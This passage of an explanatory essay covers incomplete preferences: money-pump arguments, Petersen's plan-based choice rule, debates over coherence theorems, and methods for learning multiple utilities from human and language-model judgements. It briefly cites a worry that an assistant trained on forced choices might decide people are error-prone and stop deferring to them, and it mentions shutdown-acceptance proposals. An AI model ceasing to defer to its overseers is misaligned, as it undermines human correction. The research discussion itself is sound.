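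Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, closes the hole with a rule that compares whole plans. It extends a rule from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, called Strong Maximality. That rule removes every option to which the person strictly prefers another, and then every option that she finds exactly as good as a removed one. For transitive preferences like Ana's, the second step changes nothing, so the rule leaves exactly the maximal options. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, permits a plan if it meets two conditions:

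- It is strongly maximal among the plans that are still available.
- She did not strictly prefer another such plan that was available earlier.

In the landlord's example, Ana can keep A+, swap once and keep B, or swap twice and end up with A. She prefers keeping A+ to ending up with A, so she may choose only one of the first two plans. If she takes B and then considers A, the first condition permits A because she does not rank it against B, but the second rules it out because A+ was available earlier. With the two estate agents, she may visit the first and take B or visit the second and take A+.

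Petersen proves that the rule prevents both losses that a person's preferences force and losses that they merely allow. The proofs cover someone who picks the best plan at each step and someone who works backwards from the end. Petersen gives no separate proof for someone who picks a plan once and sticks to it, because such a person never carries out a plan that they ranked below another at the start. Working backwards with Strong Maximality alone does not prevent both kinds of loss.

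The results require a person's preferences to stay the same throughout and to contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Petersen uses sets of utilities but gives each person only one probability for each event. If she re-plans at each step, the chance of an event must also not depend on what she plans to do afterwards. Working backwards with Petersen's rule removes that last condition, so the result holds even when another person predicts her plans and acts on the prediction.

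Sticking to a plan is enough to avoid exploitation, but Rabinowicz argues in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that rationality does not require it, because rationality applies to each action rather than to a whole series of actions. On that view, Ana could still make both swaps without making a mistake at either step. This does not matter much for an assistant, since its developers can build in the rule whether or not rationality requires it.

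### Does any theorem force completeness?

People who work on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a strategy when another available strategy is better. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, takes completeness as an axiom and concludes that a utility function exists. It does not show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything.

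Money pumps do concern losses, but Thornley points out that they are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. For completeness, he rejects the assumption that capable agents will not follow a rule like the one against choosing anything worse than an option already passed up. He also separates the claim that rationality requires an axiom from the claim that advanced AI systems will satisfy it. Gustafsson defends the first claim, but even if he is right, an AI system that follows such a rule loses nothing through the gaps in its preferences, so the threat of loss gives it no reason to fill them.

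A critic can turn a money pump argument into a theorem by listing every assumption as a premise, such as that the agent always accepts a swap between unranked options. The theorem would be true, but it would not apply to an agent that sometimes refuses such swaps, so the disagreement about the assumptions would remain.

### The family as a committee

The opposite assumption is that an agent never accepts a swap between unranked options. In his essay "Why Subagents?", the researcher John Wentworth imagined an agent that keeps anchovy pizza if it has anchovy and mushroom pizza if it has mushroom. Nobody can exploit this agent, but no utility function describes it. Wentworth argued that we can treat any such agent as a committee of utility maximisers who can each veto any trade. His example was a financial market. Ana's two columns can form such a committee, and her assistant then switches her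 to a new option only when it is no worse in either column.

Four years later, Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that the committee would not last, because its members would gain by making a deal. In their example, one member prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while the other prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes block the route from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. If the first agrees to let mushroom be swapped for anchovy, and the second agrees to let anchovy be swapped for pepperoni, they will end up with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

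The same thing can happen with Ana's homes. Suppose she is equally likely to start in A or B and gets one offer, which is equally likely to be A+ or B. She always accepts A+ if she is in A, because it is the same flat at a lower price. The assistant needs a policy for the two unranked swaps, from A to B and from B to A+.

| Unranked swaps that it accepts | Chance of A+ | Chance of A | Chance of B | Average scores |
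|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither (both columns have a veto) | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | (5.25, 5.25) |
| both | ½ | 0 | ½ | (5.5, 5.5) |
| only A to B | ¼ | 0 | ¾ | (2.75, 7.75) |
| only B to A+ | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | (8, 3) |

With both vetoes in place, Ana ends up in A a quarter of the time. Allowing both swaps replaces that chance of A with an equal chance of A+ and leaves her chance of B unchanged, so it is better on both columns. Because nothing else changes, this comparison doesn't depend on averaging, and Lederman's theory, which drops independence, also favours allowing both swaps.

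The offers are rarely so evenly balanced. If two offers in three are A+, Ana leaves the village too often under the deal, and her chance of B falls from ½ to ⅓. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the deal random. The swap from A to B is always allowed, even though B scores lower than A in the career-heavy column. The swap from B to A+ lowers the score in the family-heavy column, and a coin tossed in advance determines whether it is allowed. Ana then ends up in B half of the time, as before, and in A+ the other half.

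They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable whenever a person prefers one option to another and does not rank a third against either, as with A+, A and B. Such a person would do better to commit in advance to a more complete ranking. Without such triples, treating unranked options as equal gives a utility function that fits all the preferences. Which complete ranking she ends up with depends on how the members bargain.

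Thornley replies that only a short-sighted veto rule loses in this way. Incomplete preferences don't require Ana to refuse every unranked swap, and an assistant that looks ahead would not adopt that policy. Wentworth and Lorell admit a related problem with their committee, which ignores the future when it trades but considers it when it makes a deal. They think this fits cases where a designer sets the preferences beforehand. In other cases, they suggest, the members could judge each pizza by what they might later swap it for. The members would also need to agree on which offers are likely.

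If the assistant chooses its policy before it knows where Ana will start, Petersen's rule also rules out the double veto. The rule permits the other three policies in the table, none of which is better than another in both columns. So the assistant does not have to adopt one particular ranking to avoid the loss.

But each of the three matches a single utility function. An assistant with a weight on career between 0.45 and 0.5 would accept both swaps. With a weight below 0.45, it would accept only the swap from A to B, and with a weight above 0.5, only the one from B to A+. In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth makes this objection in general terms, suggesting that Petersen's agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. He is concerned with proposals to give an AI gaps in its own preferences so that it accepts being shut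 down, but the same question applies to Ana's assistant.

Petersen replies that picking one of several permitted options does not create a preference for it. If the assistant picks B from a list of A, A+ and B, it might pick A+ from the same list next time, so we cannot conclude that it prefers B to A+.

Suppose the assistant knows every possible offer and its probability, and can also choose its plan by lottery. The average scores of its plans then form a convex set. By Walley's theorem, maximality and E-admissibility coincide in this case, so every plan that no other plan beats is best at some weight. An observer who watched the assistant carry out its plan could not distinguish it from an assistant that had that weight all along. But Ana's preferences did not determine the weight, and they would have permitted another.

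### Serving one person for years

Nobody can list every home that will come on the market in the next ten years, so a real assistant will face offers it did not plan for. Suppose it gives up A+ for B, and then a flat at (12, −5) unexpectedly becomes available. Ana does not rank this flat against either B or A+, so the assistant may take it. Choosing B over A+ requires a weight on career of at most 0.45, but choosing the new flat over B requires a weight of at least 0.56. Unexpected offers can therefore lead the assistant to make choices that no single fixed utility function explains.

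Surprises can also restrict the assistant's choices. If A+ is gone and A is unexpectedly offered, an assistant that follows Petersen's extended rule for such cases has to keep B, although Ana does not rank A and B. Petersen calls this trammelling and proves that it has a limit. If the options are sorted into groups so that a person can compare any two options within a group but none across groups, at least as many options stay open to a free choice as there are groups. Among Ana's five homes, the groups are A and A+, then B, then C and D, so at least three homes stay open.

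This limit assumes that if Ana can compare x with y and y with z, she can also compare x with z. Adding the damp basement at (0, 0) breaks the assumption, since she ranks it below both A and B but does not rank A against B. Most realistic lists contain some option that is plainly worse than several unranked ones. Another of Petersen's results does not need the assumption. It lets the assistant pick any of the options still available when they are all unranked against one another and Ana prefers no option she has met to any of them.

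How much the assistant has to remember depends on its rule. Under the unanimity rule, it needs no record, because every move is an improvement, so she never ends up with a home worse than one she has already had. But as the table shows, that rule can miss gains that appear only when several decisions are considered together. An assistant that uses a weight has to use the same one for every decision. If it draws a new weight each time, it might use 0.2 to choose B over A+ and then 0.8 to choose A over B, so she ends up with A after giving up A+, as the landlord hoped. An assistant that may pick any maximal option needs a record of the options it has passed up. The record can stay short, because once it includes A+, it doesn't need to include A.

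However, past choices should not bind the assistant forever. The two swaps make Ana worse off because she spends almost no time in the village. Suppose the scores are per year and add up, and she is planning for ten years. If she stays in A+, she gets 110 career points and 10 family points. If she lives in B for t years and then moves to A, she gets 100 − 10t career points and 10t family points. This is worse than staying in A+ only if she leaves the village within a year. After five years there, she would have 50 of each, which she does not rank against 110 and 10. A rule against moving to A after giving up A+ would then block a move that her preferences allow.

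Her preferences may also change. If she moves to the village while her children are small and back to the city when they leave home, she may end up paying more for the same flat without having made a mistake. Neither Gustafsson's argument nor Petersen's proofs apply here, because both assume fixed preferences. The assistant should therefore judge the homes she has passed up by her current preferences, and ask her whether these have changed before it rules out a new offer because of an old decision.

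Sometimes every available option is worse than one she turned down. If the village house burns down and only A and the basement are left, the assistant should ignore A+ and choose A.

The record should also show that Ana did not rank A+ against B, so that the assistant does not later mistake the swap for a preference.

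## Learning a set of utilities from human judgements

An assistant can keep such a record only if it knows which pairs Ana leaves unranked, and most training data do not include this information. Developers usually learn what people want from forced choices. A language model writes two answers to a prompt, an annotator picks the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to many thousands of these picks. According to Drago and colleagues, when an annotator cannot choose, developers usually treat the comparison as an error and discard it, so the data do not record which pairs the annotator left unranked.

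### What a forced choice hides

Most reward models are based on the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. It gives each option x a single score u(x), and the chance that a person picks x over y is e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y)). If someone picks x on Monday and y on Tuesday, the model treats the reversal as random error, which is more common when the two scores are close.

Benavoli and colleagues show in their Lemma 4 that a person who makes no errors can produce the same pattern. They assume that someone with two utility functions, forced to choose between unranked options, weighs the two functions, aiming for the same weight each time but not hitting it exactly. In Ana's case, she draws a new weight w on career for every choice, from a distribution with mean t and strength s, where a higher s means the weight varies less. Let a be x's lead over y on career and b its lead on family.

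1. At weight w, she picks x if w·a + (1 − w)·b is above zero.
2. If s is large, the weight is approximately normally distributed around t, with a standard deviation of τ = √(t(1 − t)/s). We can therefore write w = t + τz, where z is a standard normal number.
3. Substituting this into step 1, she picks x if t·a + (1 − t)·b + τz(a − b) is above zero.
4. The chance of this is Φ((t·a + (1 − t)·b) / (τ·|a − b|)), where Φ(k) is the chance that a standard normal number is below k.

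Suppose t is 0.55 and s is 100, so τ is about 0.05. For A against B, a is 10 and b is −10. The numerator is 5.5 − 4.5 = 1 and the denominator is about 1, so Ana picks A about 84 per cent of the time. For C against D, a and b are both 1, so the weight has no effect in step 3 and she always picks C.

| Choice | Ana's preference | She picks the first home if w is | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | none | above 0.5 | 84% |
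| B or C | none | below 0.6 | 84% |
| A+ or B | none | above 0.45 | 98% |
| A or C | none | above 0.4 | 99.9% |
| A+ or A | A+ | any weight | 100% |
| C or D | C | any weight | 100% |

In the four unranked pairs that the table leaves out, she picks the same home more than 99.8 per cent of the time. A developer who looked for frequent reversals would therefore find only two of Ana's eight gaps. If her weight never varied, she would never reverse a choice, and her choices would be identical to those of someone with complete preferences and a weight of 0.55. So a developer can learn from forced choices how Ana gets herself to decide, but may learn little about what she prefers.

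A reward model with one score per home cannot fit these choices if it assumes the same noise for every pair, as the usual models do. At a mean weight of 0.55, A leads B by one point and C leads D by one point, but Ana sometimes picks B over A and never picks D over C. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the noise in their formula depends on the pair and is larger when the two utilities conflict. If the noise were the same for every pair, and Ana always picked A+ over A and usually picked A over B, she would also always pick A+ over B, because A+ leads B by more than it leads A. In fact she picks B over A+ 2 per cent of the time, and with a mean weight of 0.5 she would do so 16 per cent of the time. This is the small-improvement test in statistical form, but the effect shows only when the same question is repeated many times, and annotators rarely answer a question twice.

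Benavoli and colleagues conclude that "the current AI-alignment procedure is flawed from the start". They worry mainly that an assistant will conclude that people are error-prone and stop deferring to them. The harm from forced choices depends on how often annotators face options they cannot rank. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants answered "don't know" in only about 3 per cent of comparisons between simple gambles. The figure may well be higher when annotators compare answers to moral or political questions, where values conflict more.

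### Learning from choices that keep several options

A simple change is to let people keep more than one option. Benavoli and colleagues test this with a simulated person who rates numbers between 1 and 9 using two hidden utility functions. Offered 2.8 and 6.8, she keeps only 6.8, because its utilities (9.47, 3.05) are both higher than those of 2.8 (7.25, 1.79). Offered 5.2 and 6.8, she keeps both, because 6.8 has the higher first utility and 5.2, with utilities (9.1, 8.88), has the higher second one.

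The learner starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over pairs of smooth functions, and updates it on 100 such choices among 60 options. It rules out any pair of functions for which one kept option beats another on both utilities, or a rejected option beats every kept option on either utility. It recovers the hidden utilities only up to an increasing transformation of each, because without lotteries only the order of the values matters.

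An assistant can therefore use the result to find the maximal options, but not to rank lotteries or take weighted averages. For example, the terraced house M scores (6, 6) and is the best of A, B and M at any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. If we square the scores, M gets (36, 36), A gets (100, 0) and B gets (0, 100). No weight then puts M first, so Levi's rule would forbid M, which it permitted before. To determine the scales, the assistant would need to include lotteries among the options it asks about.

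The learner also cannot tell which rule the person uses to choose. The same two columns fit equally well whether Ana keeps only A and B from a list of A, B and C or keeps all three.

Someone might also keep both options because she has one utility function but cannot perceive small differences. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, she keeps both whenever their utilities differ by no more than σ. Price cuts can distinguish such a person from Ana. Suppose she would notice each cut by itself, so each adds more than σ to the flat's utility. If she does not rank the flat against the village house, the flat's utility is at most σ below the house's, so two cuts are always enough to make her prefer the flat, whereas Ana needs ten.

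Finally, a person who keeps both options may simply be indifferent. To separate these cases, the learner needs another label.

### A label for incomparable options

The value of such a label is clearest when the assistant already knows each home's career and family scores and only has to learn which weights a person accepts. Felix, Ana's future housemate, accepts career weights from 0.6 to 0.8. The assistant asks him to compare the city flat A, which is worth 10w at career weight w, with homes that each score the same on career as on family.

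| Home offered against A | Felix's answer | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|
| (5.5, 5.5) | A is better | He accepts no weight below 0.55. |
| (6.5, 6.5) | incomparable | He accepts weights on both sides of 0.65. |
| (7.5, 7.5) | incomparable | He accepts weights on both sides of 0.75. |
| (8.5, 8.5) | A is worse | He accepts no weight above 0.85. |

So the lowest weight he accepts is between 0.55 and 0.65, and the highest is between 0.75 and 0.85. If he had to pick a home each time, he would usually choose A over the second home and choose the third home over A, and the assistant would conclude that his weight is about 0.7. Strict preferences only rule weights out, so only an "incomparable" answer shows that Felix accepts weights that rank two homes differently.

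Drago and colleagues take on the harder problem in which the utilities themselves are unknown. An expert compares two records of an AI agent's behaviour and gives one of four labels: better, worse, indifferent or incomparable. The chance of each label depends on how much the first record gains over the second on each of several objectives. They require any acceptable model of the expert to meet four conditions:

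- If the gains are equal on all objectives and grow without limit, "better" becomes the likeliest label.
- If the losses are equal on all objectives and grow without limit, "worse" becomes the likeliest label.
- If the two records are almost the same on every objective, "indifferent" is the likeliest label.
- If the first record gains on some objectives and loses on others, by equal amounts that grow without limit, "incomparable" becomes the likeliest label.

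Drago and colleagues prove that these conditions make learning harder. Training minimises a loss, which for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Developers prefer this loss to be convex, or bowl-shaped, because any point that small steps cannot improve is then the best point overall. With two or more objectives, no model that meets the four conditions has a convex loss for every label.

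A convex curve that levels off at a finite height in one direction can never rise in that direction, so one that levels off in both directions must be flat. To use this fact in the proof, suppose all four losses are convex, and consider pairs in which the first record gains x on career and loses x on family, where x can be any real number.

1. At both ends, "incomparable" is the likeliest of four labels, so its probability levels off above ¼. Its loss therefore levels off in both directions and must be flat. Call its constant probability p.
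2. At x = 0, "indifferent" must be likelier than "incomparable", so its probability is above p. The two cannot add up to more than 1, so p is below ½.
3. Suppose that the probability of "indifferent" levelled off above zero at one end. Its loss could not rise towards that end, so its probability there would be at least as high as at x = 0, and so above p. But "incomparable" has to be likelier at the ends. So the probability of "indifferent" falls to zero at both ends.
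4. At each end, "better" and "worse" therefore share a probability of 1 − p. Each must stay below p, so each gets more than 1 − 2p, which is above zero. Their losses level off in both directions too, so they are flat.
5. Three of the four probabilities are now constant, so the fourth, "indifferent", is constant as well. Since it falls to zero at the ends, it is zero everywhere, which contradicts step 2.

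In practice, training may stop at a suboptimal solution. Drago and colleagues bound the error of such a solution. Part of the bound is proportional to how often the expert answers "incomparable", and that part does not shrink as the developer collects more labels. With two objectives, they can find the best solution by solving a limited number of convex problems, but they leave open how to do this with three.

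### A model of the rater and what it can recover

Their own model extends Bradley–Terry by giving each label a score, and the probability of a label is proportional to e raised to that score. The next table shows the scores for two objectives, with the settings from their experiment (α = 1, β = 0, γ = ½).

| Label | Score | A against B | C against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| better | half the sum of the gains | 0 | 1 |
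| worse | minus half the sum of the gains | 0 | −1 |
| indifferent | α | 1 | 1 |
| incomparable | γ × (difference between the gains)/√2 + β | 7.1 | 0 |

If Ana followed this model, she would call A and B incomparable 99.6 per cent of the time, and A+ and B 99.5 per cent of the time, so the model passes the small-improvement test. It does worse on C and D, giving "better" and "indifferent" 40 per cent each, because a lead of one point is small on this scale.

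The parameter γ sets how sensitive the rater is to conflict. If it is too high, the model also labels pairs incomparable when nothing conflicts. At γ = 1, an option that gains two points on family and ties on career would score 1 for "better" and 1.4 for "incomparable". Drago and colleagues show that preventing this requires γ to be below about 0.71 with two objectives, and between about 0.31 and 0.61 with three. No value works with four or more objectives. An option that gains on one objective and ties on the others should count as better, and one that gains on three and loses on one should count as incomparable, but the model measures only how far apart the gains are, not whether they have opposite signs.

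Labels alone cannot determine γ. If we shrink the difference between each home's two scores, keep their sum, and raise γ to compensate, every label keeps the same probability, so more labels would not reveal a wrong γ. If the developer sets γ at twice its true value, the fitted scores for A+ are (8.5, 3.5) instead of (11, 1), while D keeps (3, 3). A+ then beats D in both columns, although Ana does not rank them. If the developer instead sets γ at half its true value, the 40–60 lottery between A and B gets (3, 7) instead of (4, 6) and no longer beats C, so the assistant loses one of Ana's preferences.

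The model also gives meaning to the scales of the utilities, which Ana's preferences leave arbitrary. The odds of "better" against "worse" depend on the unweighted sum of the gains, so the model assumes that when the utilities conflict and Ana still states a preference, she is more likely to prefer the option with the higher total. If that assumption is wrong, the fitted scales will be wrong too.

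Drago and colleagues then ask what happens when an agent is trained on the learned rewards. With two objectives, if γ is not too low, any behaviour that is best at some weighting of the learned rewards is also best at some weighting of the true ones. In Levi's terms, the agent finds only E-admissible behaviour. If γ is too high, the agent misses the behaviour that suits extreme weightings. For example, when γ is twice its true value, the agent considers only true weights between 0.25 and 0.75.

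With three objectives, the labels determine the sum of the rewards but not how it is divided between the objectives, because the model uses only the sum and the spread, and infinitely many divisions have the same spread. The guarantee is therefore approximate. Even if γ is exactly right, the agent may choose a policy that another available policy beats on all three objectives, by up to a quarter of the widest range of any objective. With more than three objectives, the guarantee holds only for weightings close to equal.

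Their one experiment illustrates both cases. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid, and a simulated expert, which follows the model exactly, labels 5,000 pairs of its paths. With two objectives, reaching a target cell and staying near the top row, the learner recovers both rewards almost exactly, apart from a constant. With a third objective, avoiding obstacles, the learner wrongly includes part of the obstacle penalty in the other two rewards. Because the expert was simulated and the learner was given the true γ, the experiment confirms the mathematics but gives no evidence that people label this way.

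The method also assumes that the developer knows the number of objectives and can name them to the expert. A developer can name speed and safety, but Ana may not be able to list the weightings in her set. Finding the smallest number of objectives that fits given rankings is computationally intractable in general.

### Can people use the label?

Wang doubts that most people can distinguish options they cannot rank from options that are equal or unfamiliar, which is a serious problem for the four-label approach. Drago and colleagues set aside comparisons that an expert cannot make for lack of information, so their learner would treat every label given for that reason as evidence of a conflict. The human experiments give Wang's doubt some support, because many more people answered "don't know" when they lacked information.

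An assistant could avoid asking people to tell indifference from incomparability by offering only three answers, "better", "worse" and "no preference", and following up each "no preference" with the small-improvement test. Ana can answer these questions without a theory of incomparability. But each pair takes two or three questions instead of one, and the assistant would still need to check whether she lacks information.

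### Several people or several weightings

Differences between people can also be used to learn several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, described earlier, fits a set of reward models so that the share of models preferring one response to another matches the share of annotators who do. This uses disagreement that a single reward model would average away, and it works with ordinary forced choices.

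However, a calibrated set cannot show whether the disagreement lies between people or within them. If 84 per cent of the picks in a data set favour the city flat over the village house, 84 in 100 annotators may have complete preferences and always pick the flat, or all of them may be like Ana and pick it 84 per cent of the time. A calibrated set looks the same in both cases, but an assistant should treat the two groups differently. In the first case, it should learn which kind of person it is serving and act on that person's preference. In the second, it should treat the choice as hard for everyone.

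Applying the method to one person's repeated choices would not solve the problem. If Ana's weight varies around 0.55 with a strength of 100, about 95 per cent of the reward functions in a calibrated set would put a weight between 0.45 and 0.65 on career. All of these rate A above C, so nearly all of the set would support a move that Ana does not prefer. The spread of her choices measures how consistent she is when she has to decide, and it can be far narrower than the range of weightings she accepts.

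### Language models as raters and interpreters

Developers often use language models as judges in place of human annotators, so it matters whether a model's choices fit a single utility function. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items on each of four tasks. Two tasks had factual answers (which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life). The other two asked which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. To control for wording and position, they varied the prompts and presented each pair in both orders.

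They tested the condition that Ana's choices violate. Suppose a model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. If its choices came from a single score for each item plus independent noise from the same distribution, it would pick x over z at least as often as it picks x over y or y over z. In nearly every combination of model and task, violations were larger than such noise could explain. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

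Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of several orderings, chosen at random with fixed odds. Each ordering is transitive, but mixing them can produce cycles, as majority voting can. The mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did. In 8 of the 28 combinations, however, the effective number of orderings was 1.00. For the car dilemmas, it ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

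These orderings are not necessarily the family of utility functions that Wang wants an assistant to have. Several orderings can reflect confused knowledge as well as competing values. OLMo 3 7B, for example, needed the equivalent of almost five orderings to compare city populations, where only one ordering is correct. A mixture also gives its orderings fixed probabilities, whereas a family of utility functions has none. Finally, the models had to pick one item every time, so their answers, like Ana's forced choices, show how they settle a comparison but not whether they would leave it open if they could.

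An assistant also has to interpret the preferences that people state, and here the evidence is less encouraging. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's open-weight OSS-120B on questions that a given list of preferences either settled or left open. An answer to an open question counted as correct only if it said that the information was insufficient. Accuracy on these questions was much lower than on matching questions with a definite answer, and in several settings it was close to zero. The gap barely changed when answers that stated the assumption behind them were also accepted.

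The models filled the gaps systematically. If someone ranks apples above pears, pears above plums and plums above figs, her ranking does not determine whether she would prefer an apple and a fig to a pear and a plum. On almost every question like this, all four models favoured the bundle that contained the single best item, usually without stating an assumption, even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20.

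When the list gave only some comparisons between single items, the models had to look for a chain of comparisons linking the two items in question. Claude and Gemini tended to commit to an answer when no chain existed, sometimes by counting how many other items each of the two beat. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and call items incomparable when a chain did exist. Adding "there is not enough information to decide" to a list of possible answers made Gemini better at recognising open questions, but it led Claude to choose that option when the question had a definite answer.

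An assistant with the first habit would invent preferences for Ana. If she has said only that she prefers A+ to A, C to D, and A+ to the damp basement, counting wins would put A+ above C, two to one. An assistant with the other habit would miss preferences that follow from what she has said, and ask her about easy choices. All four models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. But the right answer about A+ and C is only that Ana's statements do not settle how she compares them. She may have an unstated preference or none at all, and the assistant has to ask her to find out which.
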